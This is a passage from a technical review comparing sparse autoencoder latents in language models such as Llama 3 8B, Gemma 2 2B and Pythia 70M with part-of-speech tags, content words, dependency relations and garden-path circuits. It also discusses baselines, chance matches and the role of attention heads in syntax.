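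Two further comparisons use the same labels and the same kind of classifier but replace the latents with other inputs. One uses the input embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, where each token has the same vector in every sentence. If latents do no better than embeddings, as Bondielli and colleagues found for overall accuracy, the score alone is no evidence that the latents use context. The other comparison uses the raw activations the SAE was trained on, called a dense baseline because nearly all the numbers are nonzero. The SAE computes its latents from these activations, so it can make information easier to find but can't add any.

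Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, show that results can be misleading without a dense baseline. They assembled 113 binary classification tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. Almost none of the tasks concern grammar. They trained probes on 16 or 128 latents from SAEs for Gemma 2 9B and compared them with five ordinary methods applied to the raw activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network.

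Picking the best probe by test score would favor whichever set had more probes, so the researchers chose the best method for each task on separate validation data, once with SAE probes among the candidates and once without. They then compared the two choices on test data. They selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly when SAE probes were available. Adding SAE probes also gave no average gain with few training examples, unbalanced classes or incorrect labels.

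The result depended heavily on the strength of the baseline. SAE probes that used only the last token of each text outperformed the baselines on 2.2 percent of tasks. When the SAE probes could use all the tokens but the baselines still used only the last, the figure rose to 19.6 percent. It fell to 8.7 percent when the baselines could also use all the tokens.

Some latents scored well for the wrong reason. One separated AI-written from human-written text with an AUC (the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one) of 0.82, but it fired mainly on punctuation, and the AI-written texts in the dataset more often ended with a period. Another detected the phrase *living room* with an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French, where it did not fire on the phrase at all. Testing only in English would not have shown that this latent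 was tied to English wording. Errors in the labels can also cause disagreement. A latent that appeared to fire on ungrammatical sentences often disagreed with a dataset's labels where the labels were wrong.

Latents can match grammatical categories even when a dense baseline outperforms them. A dense probe shows whether a category can be recovered from the activations, but it doesn't divide the category into parts that one can inspect, which is why Bondielli and colleagues use an SAE. The baseline is most informative when a dense probe easily recovers a category and no small group of latents does, because the language model then encodes the category but the SAE has failed to isolate it.

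### Chance matches and the first token

With 131,000 latents to search, some will match any label by chance. Bondielli and colleagues guard against this by choosing latents on one part of the treebank and scoring them on another. Another safeguard is to shuffle the labels and repeat the whole selection. Kialy and colleagues looked for latents that ranked among the 100 most associated with slang in each of English, Hebrew and Russian, and found 9 at one layer and 10 at another. In 10,000 repetitions with shuffled labels, they found an average of 0.74 such latents and a maximum of 7.

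Bondielli and colleagues also replaced some or all of their chosen latents with random ones, and classification became much worse. This shows that not just any few hundred latents would do. The test is fairly easy to pass, though, because most latents in a large dictionary fire rarely, so a random set will provide little information about most words. Random latents that fire as often as the chosen ones would make a better comparison.

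A latent that responds to a token's position can also look like one that responds to grammar. Bondielli and colleagues found latents that fire on the first token, and in short test sentences such as *I see the dog* these looked like pronoun latents. When the researchers put *1.* in front of each sentence, the latents fired on the number instead. The problem also arises with natural sentences. Those in GUM average under 18 tokens, so if the model processes each sentence separately, about 6 percent of all tokens are the first in their sentence.

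*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) describes a likely cause. Language models produce extremely large activations at certain positions, mostly at the start of the text in Llama models, and an SAE has to use some of its latents to reconstruct them. In Llama 3.1 8B, Delisle and Tan found 62 latents that fired almost exclusively at the first position, and only 3 percent of them reappeared when they retrained the SAE with a different random seed. Leaving the first position out of the scores would remove most of this effect in Llama, but not in every model. In Qwen 2.5 7B, a single direction still accounted for 99.7 percent of the variation in the activations after they excluded the first position.

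## Part-of-speech tags compared with latents

Bondielli and colleagues made the fullest comparison of latents with part-of-speech tags and found that no single latent accounts for any tag. They used Llama 3 8B and a TopK SAE that the research group EleutherAI had trained on the model's residual stream at layer 30, close to the output. They ran these on the GUM treebank and on short sentences they wrote using 160 nouns and 20 verbs.

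For each of the 17 tags, the researchers looked for the smallest group of top-ranked latents that covers 95 percent of the words with that tag. These groups are much smaller than the sets of latents used by the classifiers that produced the rankings. The noun classifier gave nonzero weights to 10,043 latents, but the top 34 covered 95 percent of the words tagged as nouns.

The 17 groups contain 498 different latents, or 0.4 percent of the dictionary, and 12 percent of these belong to more than one group. Bondielli and colleagues trained a classifier to choose among all 17 tags using only these latents. Its accuracy was 0.87 in cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the data for testing, and 0.89 in a second evaluation. Its macro F1 (the average of the 17 tags' F1 scores, with rare and common tags weighted equally) was 0.76 in cross-validation and 0.81 in the second evaluation.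 Lowering the 95 percent threshold until about a third as many latents remained lowered the scores by around five points. Replacing half of the 498 latents with random ones reduced accuracy to 0.69, and replacing all of them reduced it to 0.24. Labeling every word a noun would give an accuracy of about 0.17.

The classifier does much worse on rare tags. F1 was 0.90 for nouns and verbs and 0.96 for coordinating conjunctions, but 0.52 for interjections, 0.49 for symbols and 0.24 for X, the tag for words that fit nowhere else. It found 88 percent of the X words, but only 14 percent of the words it labelled X had that tag. These scores cover 177,410 words, about 70 percent of the treebank, so they may come from the training data and overstate how well the classifier does on new text.

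### The size of each group

The group sizes and the last column of this table are derived from figures reported by Bondielli and colleagues. The last column gives the average number of groups, out of 17, that have at least one latent firing on a word with the tag. A value of 1 would normally mean that only the group for that tag fires.

| Tag | Latents in the group | Unseen cases covered | Groups firing |
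|---|---|---|---|
| CCONJ (*and*, *or*) | 4 | 98% | 3.7 |
| PUNCT (punctuation) | 7 | 95% | 2.8 |
| PART (*to*, *not*) | 8 | 99% | 3.1 |
| DET (determiners) | 11 | 98% | 2.8 |
| NUM (numerals) | 12 | 99% | 2.9 |
| ADP (prepositions) | 16 | 98% | 2.8 |
| SCONJ (*because*, *if*) | 17 | 98% | 4.4 |
| PRON (pronouns) | 20 | 97% | 4.3 |
| SYM (symbols) | 26 | 89% | 3.0 |
| AUX (auxiliaries) | 28 | 95% | 3.2 |
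| NOUN (common nouns) | 34 | 95% | 2.8 |
| INTJ (interjections) | 38 | 92% | 9.9 |
| VERB (verbs) | 52 | 95% | 3.1 |
| PROPN (proper nouns) | 60 | 97% | 3.6 |
| ADV (adverbs) | 72 | 96% | 4.4 |
| ADJ (adjectives) | 81 | 94% | 3.1 |
| X (other) | 82 | 73% | 6.0 |

Most groups cover new text about as well as the text used to choose them, so they are not just lists of words from the training data, but they overlap a good deal. The distinctiveness ratio averages 0.27, against a chance level of 0.06. Some of the overlap comes from shared word forms. *After* and *since* can be prepositions or subordinating conjunctions, and the groups for those two tags often fire together. The verb and noun groups overlap on words such as *drink*. The adjective group also fires often on nouns, which Bondielli and colleagues attribute to adjectives' role as noun modifiers.

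Conjunctions, particles and determiners have the smallest groups. Bondielli and colleagues take the ordering of group sizes mainly as a measure of lexical variety, since latents for single forms could cover such small classes, and they advise against reading it as evidence that the model represents these classes more abstractly. Their own sentences support this interpretation. The determiner latents behaved identically across sentences where the determiner was always *the*, and varied only in the templates where *a* and *an* alternated with no determiner at all. English also has only a few dozen auxiliary forms, including contractions, so the 28 auxiliary latents could be close to one per form.

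Lexical variety doesn't explain the order among the open classes, however. English has many more nouns than adverbs, yet nouns need 34 latents and adverbs need 72. If 34 latents cover 95 percent of noun occurrences, each must cover at least 2.8 percent on average, and no English noun is nearly that common in mixed text. At least some of the 34 must therefore respond to many different nouns, which is the study's best evidence for something broader than individual words. It is unclear how many of these latents are specific to nouns, since the group could also include latents that fire on most nouns and most verbs.

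### Dominant latents

A few classifiers rely heavily on one latent. Latent 75751 has a weight of about 5.5 in the determiner classifier, and latent 34665 has a weight of about 4.3 in the coordinating conjunction classifier. The punctuation classifier also has a dominant latent, with a weight of about 5.5, and the pronoun and verb classifiers have weaker ones, with weights of about 2.7 and 2.2. No latent stands out for adjectives, adverbs or proper nouns, where the largest weights are between 0.7 and 0.8.

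These are the closest the study comes to one latent per category, but a large weight does not mean wide coverage, and Bondielli and colleagues don't report precision or recall for any single latent. The determiner group needs eleven latents, which means the first ten together fire on fewer than 95 percent of determiners, so latent 75751 cannot be a complete determiner latent. It could be a latent for *the*, by far the most common determiner in English, and latent 34665 could be a latent for *and*. Testing whether latent 75751 also fires on *this*, and latent 34665 on *or*, would show whether each is specific to one word.

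Several other latents rank near the top for tags with little in common. One is among the ten strongest for auxiliaries, coordinating conjunctions and particles, and another for determiners, pronouns and punctuation. Bondielli and colleagues suggest that these latents have more than one function. The latents could also represent something the tags don't capture, such as whether a word is short and frequent.

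### Short sentences and other layers

Bondielli and colleagues wrote sentences from simple templates such as *There is a dog*, *I see the dog* and *I walk*, with variants that use the past tense or add an adjective, an adverb or final punctuation. The right group nearly always fired (average recall 0.94), but so did many wrong ones (average precision 0.19), so about five groups fired on each word, usually including the right one.

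Some of the false alarms come from the latents for the first token of a text. In a sentence of two or three words, the first word is a large share of the data. Precision was 0.16 for sentences like *I walk*, 0.18 with an adverb added and 0.19 with punctuation as well, as one would expect if the first word caused many of the errors. Measuring precision without the first word would show how many. Recall was 0.80 to 0.85 for *There is* sentences and about 0.97 for the others, possibly because the templates count this *there* as a pronoun, although it has the same form as the adverb.

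Adding *loyal* to *There is a dog* made more of the adjective latents fire, as it should, but some adjective latents fired even without an adjective. A list of active latents therefore wouldn't reliably show which parts of speech a sentence contains.

The researchers repeated the main steps at layers 2 and 15. The totals hardly changed: 530 latents at layer 2, 501 at layer 15 and 498 at layer 30, with accuracy between 0.87 and 0.88. They conclude that the organization is stable through the model, with some redistribution among tags. That is fair for the totals, but individual tags changed a lot:

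| | Layer 2 | Layer 15 | Layer 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latents for prepositions | 71 | 35 | 16 |
| Latents for subordinating conjunctions | 7 | 51 | 17 |
| Latents for nouns | 12 | 38 | 34 |
| Latents for proper nouns | 22 | 47 | 60 |
| Mean distinctiveness | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.27 |

At layer 2, twelve latents are enough to cover nouns, but the groups are also at their least distinctive. The noun group would show both results if it contained a few latents that fire on a large share of all words. A small group therefore does not necessarily mean that the category is well defined.

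### How much word identity explains

Bondielli and colleagues conclude that "lexical identity plays a minor role" in their results. They base this on the random-tag control. A probe on the latents reached an accuracy of 0.54 and a macro F1 of 0.42 on the random tags, compared with 0.88 and 0.78 on the real ones. (Their text gives 0.97 for the last figure and their table gives 0.78. The table is almost certainly right, because they describe the gap as 34 to 37 points, and 0.97 would make it 55.)

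The control accuracy of 0.54 is high for tags unrelated to grammar, so the latents at layer 30 still identify individual words quite well. The gap shows that the probe does more than memorize arbitrary pairs of words and tags, but the gap could still come from information about word meaning.

Hewitt and Liang passed ELMo's context-free word vectors through a network with random weights, which had learned nothing about how words combine. A linear probe on its output still scored 96.3 percent on real part-of-speech tags, 20.6 points above its score on random ones. A sizeable gap between real and random tags can therefore come from what the word vectors contain about words. The tag set and model differ from those of Bondielli and colleagues, so the sizes of the two gaps aren't directly comparable. Hewitt and Liang also note that word identity is a strong cue for part of speech. They suggest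 this may explain why ELMo's first contextual layer gave slightly better tagging than its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent) despite a smaller gap.

The baselines in the study by Bondielli and colleagues make the claim harder still to accept:

| Input to the probe | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE latents | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Input embeddings | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Raw activations at layer 30 | 0.92 | 0.84 |

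The probe on input embeddings, which carry no information about context, does exactly as well as the probe on latents. The two probes may still be right about different words. For instance, the latents might do better on ambiguous words and worse on rare ones. Scoring ambiguous words separately would show whether the latents do better on them.

The probe on raw activations mistags 8 percent of words, compared with 12 percent for the probe on latents. Layer 30 therefore contains information about tags that a linear probe can't get from the latents, so at least part of the weakness is in the SAE and not in the language model. For locating the information, though, 498 latents are easier to inspect than 4,096 numbers that are almost all active on every word.

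A safer conclusion is that memorization of arbitrary labels plays a minor role, while information about individual words may account for most of the accuracy. This is compatible with the argument about nouns, because a latent can respond to hundreds of different nouns using only information about the words themselves.

### Latents for content words

Bondielli and colleagues started from the tags and looked for latents. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, started from the dense latents, which fire on more than a tenth of all tokens, and tried to find out what each one responds to. Their SAEs had about 16,000 latents each and covered every layer of Gemma 2 2B, a smaller model from Google.

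They ran 10,000 sentences from the tagged Brown corpus through the model and merged the corpus's fine-grained tags into broader categories such as noun, verb, article and preposition. They then used AUC to measure how well a token's category predicts whether a given latent fires. No single part of speech predicted firing very well, though common and proper nouns together did better than verbs. The best predictor was a category they created, "meaningful words", which combines nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. It gave an AUC of about 0.8 for many dense latents in the early layers.

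These are the open classes of Universal Dependencies (UD) except interjections, which Sun and colleagues had counted as nouns. The latents therefore correspond to the distinction linguists make between content words and function words, which UD's part-of-speech tags don't mark directly.

A latent can reach an AUC close to 0.8 while missing most meaningful words. When both the category and the firing are yes-or-no values, the AUC is the average of two percentages: the percentage of tokens on which the latent fires that are meaningful words, and the percentage of tokens on which it does not fire that are not meaningful words. Suppose half of all tokens are meaningful words, and a latent fires only on a fifth of those. The first percentage is 100 and the second is 56, so the AUC is 0.78. This passes the cutoff of 0.75 that Sun and colleagues used to classify a latent, although the latent misses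 four out of five meaningful words. The score resembles precision more than recall, so some of these latents may cover only a small part of the open classes.

Sun and colleagues chart the number of such latents at each layer but give no total. The latents are concentrated in layers 0 to 4 of the model's 26, where they account for most of a temporary rise in the number of latents firing on just over 5 or 10 percent of tokens. The number of latents firing on more than 20 percent shows no similar rise. They therefore suspect that the fluctuation comes from chance in SAE training rather than a difference in what those layers represent. The chart may also undercount the latents, because a latent that passed several tests went into the class with the highest priority, and the class for meaningful words ranked second to last.

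At layer 2, for example, one latent fires on content words, while its partner, which points in nearly the opposite direction, fires on proper nouns and on function words such as *the* and *in*. The pair roughly separates content words from function words, but it groups proper nouns with the function words. At layer 3, another latent fires selectively on proper nouns in a sample document. This latent is a candidate for a one-to-one match with a tag, but proper nouns make up less than 6 percent of the words in GUM. A latent that fires on over 10 percent of tokens probably fires on other kinds of words too, unless the text contains many names that the tokenizer splits into several pieces.

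Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a similar case in a transcoder with 30 million features. A transcoder is a relative of the SAE that learns to reproduce the output of a model's layers from their input. The researchers could interpret six of the ten features that fired most often. The most frequent responded to content words, and others responded to commas, newlines or places where a sentence might end. These notes are preliminary, but the case suggests that content-word features aren't limited to one model or to small dictionaries.

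It is less certain that any particular dense latent is a natural unit. According to *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, SAEs trained from different random starting points recover the same subspace of dense latents, but not the same individual latents. A content-word latent in one SAE could therefore appear in another as two latents that mix content words with, say, position in the sentence. The number of dense latents also depends on the SAE's design. *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not* adds a small channel with no sparsity requirement alongside the SAE, which removes up to 84 percent of the dense latents at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Most of the content-word latents are in layers well before that, but a similar channel at layer 2 might absorb those as well.

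### Whether the two results conflict

The two studies' results don't necessarily conflict. Bondielli and colleagues looked for latents matching each of 17 tags and report groups of latents, while Sun and colleagues report single latents that match a union of several tags. Neither study found a latent that fires on all nouns and little else. A content-word latent would help a classifier tell nouns from determiners but not from verbs, so it could belong to the noun, verb and adjective groups at once. It would appear as overlap between those groups in Bondielli and colleagues' tables.

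If the two models are alike, such latents would be most likely at layer 2 of Llama 3 8B, where the noun group is smallest and the groups overlap most. This match is only suggestive, because the studies used different models, dictionary sizes and types of SAE, and neither measured what the other did. A direct test would be to count how often each of the twelve noun latents at layer 2 fires on verbs and adjectives.

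The only real tension between the findings concerns proper nouns. Bondielli and colleagues needed 22 latents to cover them at layer 2, whereas Sun and colleagues show one latent at layer 3 that seems to fire selectively on them. Sun and colleagues don't report how many proper nouns this latent misses, so both findings could be correct.

### What the comparison leaves open

Both studies analyze only English, where many words can be several parts of speech without changing form and endings give fairly little information. In a language with case endings, latents might follow the endings instead, and the groups could look quite different. Bondielli and colleagues also tested only one SAE per layer of one model. They acknowledge that the training procedure and degree of sparsity could affect the results, and without a second SAE it is impossible to say whether the 34 noun latents would reappear.

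They made no interventions either, so the groups show which latents predict a tag, not which ones the model uses. These can differ even for a simple grammatical property. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in Pythia 70M, a very small model, more latents mark plural nouns than affect the verb's form when researchers alter them.

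## Dependency relations and phrases compared with latents

No published study appears to have scored SAE latents against the dependency relations or phrases of a whole treebank, as Bondielli and colleagues did for part-of-speech tags. One likely reason is that a latent fires on a single token, whereas dependencies and most phrases involve more than one word. The closest evidence comes from a few dozen ambiguous sentences, in which some latents clearly follow sentence structure but few match a single UD relation.

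### Reducing a tree to labels on single words

To get around this, a study could give each word labels that summarize its place in the tree:

| Word | Relation to its head | Depth | Phrases that start here | Phrases that end here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | det | 2 | S, NP | none |
| guitarist | nsubj | 1 | none | NP |
| knew | root | 0 | VP | none |
| the | det | 2 | NP | none |
| song | obj | 1 | none | NP, VP, S |

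Depth is the number of arcs between a word and the root. Depth may correspond to geometry in the activations rather than to any latent.

*Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) treats a dependency as an edge with a direction and a type, but a relation label records only the type. A latent could match the subject label nsubj perfectly even if the model didn't represent which verb each subject belongs to. Many relation labels also follow from the part of speech. Nearly every word with the relation det is a determiner, so a latent for *the* would match the relation about as well as the tag. A fair test has to compare words with the same tag, such as nouns that are subjects and nouns that are objects.

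Phrase labels can depend on words that a left-to-right model hasn't processed yet. At *song*, for example, the noun phrase might be over, or it might continue with *that her father wrote*, so a latent there can at best mark a place where the phrase could end.

Parsers that work with one label per word face a similar difficulty. *Dependency Graph Parsing as Sequence Labeling* (2024) turns dependency structure into labels on single words, but still predicts the type of each relation from the vectors of both words. A study of latents could likewise score pairs, with one latent on each word. But a dictionary of 131,072 latents has about 17 billion ordered pairs, so chance matches would be a much bigger problem than for single latents. It would take less computation to look only at the later of the two words, which is the first point where the model has processed both.

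### The missing comparison

Bondielli and colleagues leave dependency relations to future work. They say earlier linguistic studies of SAEs mostly examined isolated phenomena, such as subject-verb agreement, or broad properties, such as a text's language.

In *The Grammar of Transformers*, Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) reviewed 337 articles on syntax in transformer language models, with a cutoff of July 2025, and found that dependency and constituency structure were among the most studied phenomena. But BERT and its variants account for 58 percent of the results in their database, so much of this literature concerns models that use context from both sides of a word, unlike most models with SAEs. Only 19 percent of the studies intervene on the model.

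One SAE study that does use syntactic positions, *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), compares SAE latents with known concepts that each pair a position with a word, such as "subject: actor" or "verb: see". Ordinary TopK SAEs matched these concepts less well than SAEs trained with an extra term that pushed latents toward them. The SAEs took one vector per sentence, not one per word. Because every concept includes a particular word, the comparison can't show whether any latent stands for subjects in general.

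Results on ordinary activations suggest what a treebank comparison might find. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, took 49 nouns that occur at least ten times as a subject and ten times as an object in six English UD treebanks. For each noun i in each role c, they averaged the model's activations and split the average M into parts:

M(i, c) = μ + α(i) + β(c) + γ(i, c).

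Here μ is the overall average, α is what the noun contributes in either role, β is what all the nouns share in that role, and γ is whatever is specific to that noun in that role. Across six models, α accounted for 83 to 90 percent of the structure, β for 5 to 10 percent and γ for 5 to 9 percent. For words used as both nouns and verbs, γ was larger, at 10 to 25 percent, so grammatical role seems less tied to particular words than part of speech is.

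The shared part β is a single direction that separates subjects from objects, and a latent could in principle represent it. An SAE would still gain far more from latents for word identity, which accounts for most of the variation between these averages. After Houghton and colleagues removed the shared direction, a probe could still tell a noun's subject uses from its object uses with 80 to 84 percent accuracy, against 50 percent by chance, so a single subject latent would probably miss some of the information that separates subjects from objects.

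All six models read left to right, so the probe must be using earlier words to recognize subjects that precede their verbs. It may be relying only on whether a verb has already appeared.

### Latents behind garden-path readings

Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, came closest to finding latents for relations. They used garden-path sentences, which at first suggest one structure and then turn out to have another. In *The guitarist knew the song*, *song* is the object of *knew*, but if the sentence continues with *was too long*, *song* is the subject of a new clause. Similarly, in *After the politician signed the bill*, *the bill* can be the object of *signed* or the subject of the main clause, as in *After the politician signed the bill was all over the news*.

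The words up to the last noun are the same whichever structure follows, so the model's next-word prediction indicates which structure it favors. Hanna and Mueller compared the probability of *was* with that of a period (for the *knew* sentences) or a comma (for the *signed* sentences). They used 24 sentences of each type and dropped a third type because both continuations were improbable. As a check, they changed the verb to rule out one structure: *The guitarist wrote the song* allows only the object reading, and *The guitarist said the song* allows only the clause reading. In both models they tested, Pythia 70M and Gemma 2 2B, the probabilities shifted toward the reading that the new verb allowed. On the ambiguous versions, both models favored the object reading after *signed* and the clause reading after *knew*.

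The next step was to find the latents responsible. Ablating tens of thousands of latents one at a time would be slow, so Hanna and Mueller estimated the effect of each ablation as

effect ≈ a × (average slope of m as the activation goes from 0 to a),

where a is the latent's activation and m is the difference between the probabilities of the two continuations. They averaged the slope over ten steps and kept the latents with an estimated effect above 0.1 in either direction. Such a set of components, together with the links between them, is called a circuit. In Pythia 70M, the circuit for the *signed* sentences has 65 latents and the one for the *knew* sentences has 155. With a slightly higher cutoff, the circuits in Gemma 2 2B have 182 and 179.

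Hanna and Mueller labelled all of these latents by hand because they had found that language models annotate syntactic latents poorly. In Pythia 70M, the great majority detect single words and are in the embeddings or the first two layers. One fires only on *the*. These single-word latents affect which reading the model prefers, even though a word like *the* fits both equally well. Latents for subjects, objects and the ends of clauses appear in the later layers. Some other latents fire on nearly all text or follow no pattern the researchers could identify.

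The circuits are far from complete explanations. Hanna and Mueller measured this with faithfulness, the average over sentences of

(m with only the circuit − m with nothing) / (m with the full model − m with nothing),

where m is now a difference in logits, the scores that the model converts into probabilities. A value of 1 means that the circuit reproduces the full model's preference. In Pythia 70M, faithfulness was 0.20 for the *knew* sentences and 3.48 for the *signed* sentences. The first circuit therefore recovers about a fifth of the preference, while the second produces a preference more than three times too strong. Hanna and Mueller think that the second circuit lacks many latents that favor the object reading. An average of ratios can also become very large if the denominator is close to zero for a few of the 24 sentences. In Gemma 2 2B the values were only 0.07 and 0.23. Getting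 close to 1 would take many hundreds of latents in Pythia and over a thousand in Gemma, too many to label by hand.

### Reversing the preferred reading

To test whether the labelled latents affect Pythia 70M's predictions, Hanna and Mueller changed the latents' values while the model processed the ambiguous sentences. In the *signed* sentences, they set the subject latents to 2.0 and the object latents to zero at the last noun. They also set the latents for clause endings to 2.0 at the verb and to zero at the noun, as if the clause had ended at *signed*. The model's preference switched from the comma to *was*. In the *knew* sentences, they reversed the settings for the subject and object latents and turned off the latents for verbs that introduce a clause. The preference switched from *was* to the period. Changing the same number of randomly chosen latents had no effect.

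The result also held on a benchmark with 7,952 sentences of the first type and 7,948 of the second, so it doesn't depend on the original 48 sentences. It was less clear in Gemma 2 2B. The preference reversed in the *signed* sentences, but in the *knew* sentences the probability of a period rose only from 0.000005 to 0.004, while that of *was* fell to about one in a billion. This made the period more likely than *was*, but the model gave nearly all the probability to other words.

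These interventions are good evidence that the latents affect the prediction, but weaker evidence that the grammatical labels are right. Hanna and Mueller had selected the latents by their estimated effect on this same preference, so raising those that favor one reading and silencing those that favor the other should shift the preference whatever the latents represent. Random latents are also a weaker control than word detectors from the same circuit with equally large estimated effects would be.

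The syntactic latents seem to matter less outside next-word prediction. Hanna and Mueller asked Gemma 2 2B questions such as *Did the boy feed the chicken?* after the sentence *The boy fed the chicken smiled*. The circuits for answering shared at most 0.2 percent of their latents with the earlier circuits, and changing the subject and object latents had little effect on the answers. Many of the most influential latents simply promoted *Yes* or *No*.

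### How the latents line up with UD relations

Hanna and Mueller illustrate four latents from Pythia 70M with example texts. The first number for each latent is its layer. The last column compares their descriptions of the latents with Universal Dependencies (UD).

| Latent | Fires on | Nearest UD relation |
|---|---|---|
| 0/8234 | the word *the* | det, but only one of its words |
| 3/835 | subjects of embedded clauses | nsubj, but only some subjects |
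| 4/8505 | object nouns and nouns in prepositional phrases | obj, obl and nmod together |
| 4/14907 | ends of subordinate clauses | none |

None of the four latents matches exactly one relation, though latent 3/835 comes closest. Its examples include *complaint* in *determine if a complaint has merit*, which is an nsubj in UD, as is the subject of a main clause. Describing the latent in UD terms requires two arcs, one showing that the noun is the subject of a verb and another showing that this verb heads a clause that depends on another verb.

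Latent 4/8505 merges three relations that UD separates: obj for objects, obl for most prepositional phrases that modify a verb, and nmod for those that modify a noun. Hanna and Mueller suggest that the latent may reflect something like accusative case, which English shows only in pronouns, such as *him* in both *saw him* and *with him*. The mismatch also depends partly on UD treating the noun, rather than the preposition, as the head of a prepositional phrase. If the preposition were the head, the noun would depend on it much as an object depends on its verb, and the latent would look less like a mixture.

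Latent 4/14907 marks a boundary. UD has no label for the last word of a clause, although one can work it out from the tree. A phrase treebank shows it directly as a closing bracket. The latent may be broader than its description. One of its examples begins *after years of watching youtube videos on that topic*, a prepositional phrase containing a clause, so the latent might respond wherever an opening modifier could end.

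The latents for verbs that introduce a clause also differ from UD in which word they are tied to. Hanna and Mueller turned them off at *knew*, but UD puts the label for such a clause, ccomp, on the embedded clause's verb, which comes after *knew* and so isn't yet available to the model. A study that scored latents only against each word's relation to its own head would miss these latents.

All of these descriptions rest on each latent's strongest examples, and Hanna and Mueller didn't measure precision or recall on a treebank.

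Comparing latents with a treebank could also count reasonable activations as errors. In the ambiguous sentences, more than half of the latents for each reading were active. It makes sense for both groups to be active at *song* in *The guitarist knew the song*, because the word could be either an object or a subject at that point. The annotator has seen the whole sentence and gives *song* one relation, so any comparison would count the latents for the other reading as false alarms.

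### A parse probe that uses some of the same latents

Hanna and Mueller connected their latents to a treebank indirectly. They trained a probe on the Penn Treebank that takes Pythia 70M's activations at two words and predicts which word depends on the other, if either does. The probe mostly predicted a dependency between the verb and the last noun in the *signed* sentences and none in the *knew* sentences, which agrees with the model's next-word preferences.

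They then used the same attribution method to find the latents that most affect the probe's choice between an arc and no arc. If a circuit had n latents in a layer, they took the top n for the probe and counted how many were also in the circuit. The overlap was 60 to 80 percent in the embeddings and 35 to 45 percent in layers 3 and 4, where most of the syntactic latents are. The overlap expected by chance is close to zero.

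Hanna and Mueller's conclusion that the same latents underlie both results is only partly true. More than half of the latents in layers 3 and 4 differ, and the overlap is greatest in the embeddings, where the latents mostly detect words. The probe also leaves out the type of relation, so it cannot show whether a latent distinguishes subjects from objects. Still, this result comes closest to linking individual latents to annotated dependencies.

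### Whether attention heads carry the relations

An attention head seems better suited than a latent to representing a dependency, because a head connects two tokens. At each token, a head assigns a weight to that token and every earlier one, then copies information from them in proportion to those weights. If a head's largest weight at each verb falls on the verb's subject, those largest weights match the nsubj arcs. Graichen and colleagues report that earlier reviews attribute at least some syntactic relations to specialized heads of this kind. Hanna and Mueller note that no one has found a single head that does general parsing.

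An attention head can follow a dependency relation without the model relying on that attention. In *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, Timkey and Linzen (2026) tested four heads in GPT-2 small that earlier work had identified as attending from verbs to their subjects. They used 48 sentence openings such as *The woman by the window is*, where *amused* would describe the woman and *dusty* the window. At the verb, they forced the four heads to attend only to *window*.

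Timkey and Linzen's score is 1 if the model chooses between the two adjectives as it does after *The woman is*, and 0 if it chooses as it does after *The window is*. Intervening on the subject heads lowered the score from 0.94 to 0.72. It should have dropped below 0.5 if these heads determined which noun the model treats as the subject. Timkey and Linzen also repeated the intervention on random sets of four heads. On a measure based on the two adjectives, the random sets had a larger effect than the subject heads in 12.3 percent of simulations. On a measure based on all possible next words, they did so in 3.5 percent. With a 5 percent threshold, only the second result shows a special role for the subject heads.

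Timkey and Linzen suggest that information about the subject may also be available elsewhere in the network. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) offers the same explanation for heads in a translation model that attend to a relevant relation but whose attention can be changed without affecting accuracy. Much of the syntactic processing may happen outside attention heads. In the ablations reported in *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information* (2026), MLP blocks, which process each token separately, accounted for 65 percent of the causal contribution to syntactic transformations and attention for 35 percent, with no single head acting as a bottleneck.

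Individual heads matter more in some other tasks. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) studies translation into languages that order nouns and adjectives differently. In Llama 3 8B and Aya Expanse 8B, replacing the output of one head shifted the model toward the other word order without much affecting which language it used.

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, found a single attention head with a large effect on subject-verb agreement. They gave Pythia 1B openings such as *The keys to the cabinet* and measured whether it preferred *are* to *is*. Their final circuit has ten neurons at the subject that respond strongly to plurals, one head in layer 13 that moves this information to the end of the phrase, and eight neurons at that position that affect the choice of verb. Replacing the circuit's activations with average values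 removed 78 percent of the preference for the correct verb. Replacing them with activations from the sentence with *key* produced 83 percent of the change caused by swapping the noun itself. Nearly all of the head's effect passed through one direction in its 256-dimensional output.

The heads that did this job changed during training. Pythia 1B had learned agreement by step 2,000 of 143,000, when two heads in layer 15 carried most of the information. By step 18,000, the layer 13 head had become the most important, with little change in accuracy. Yao and colleagues also studied ten training runs of a smaller model, Pythia 410M, and in every run the set of top three heads changed between step 2,000 and the end.

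The two studies chose their heads differently, which may explain why one found a much stronger effect. Timkey and Linzen tested heads whose attention follows the relation, whereas Yao and colleagues looked for heads that affect the output. The heads in GPT-2 small link the verb to its subject, as the UD arc does. Pythia 1B has to predict the verb's form before the verb appears, so its head moves information from *keys* to *cabinet*. In *the keys to the cabinet*, UD connects those two words with an nmod arc, not nsubj. In *The keys that scratched the cabinet*, UD has no arc between them. A head can therefore be essential for agreement without following the treebank's subject relation.

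Heads and latents are compatible explanations, because a head computes its weights from the vectors at the tokens it connects. Something in those vectors has to distinguish *keys* from *cabinet* as the noun to attend to. The circuit that Yao and colleagues describe carries the subject's number but doesn't explain how the head finds the subject. Latents like the subject detectors in Pythia 70M could provide that information. One could test this by ablating those latents and checking whether the head attends to the wrong noun.

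## Experiments with artificial languages whose grammar is known

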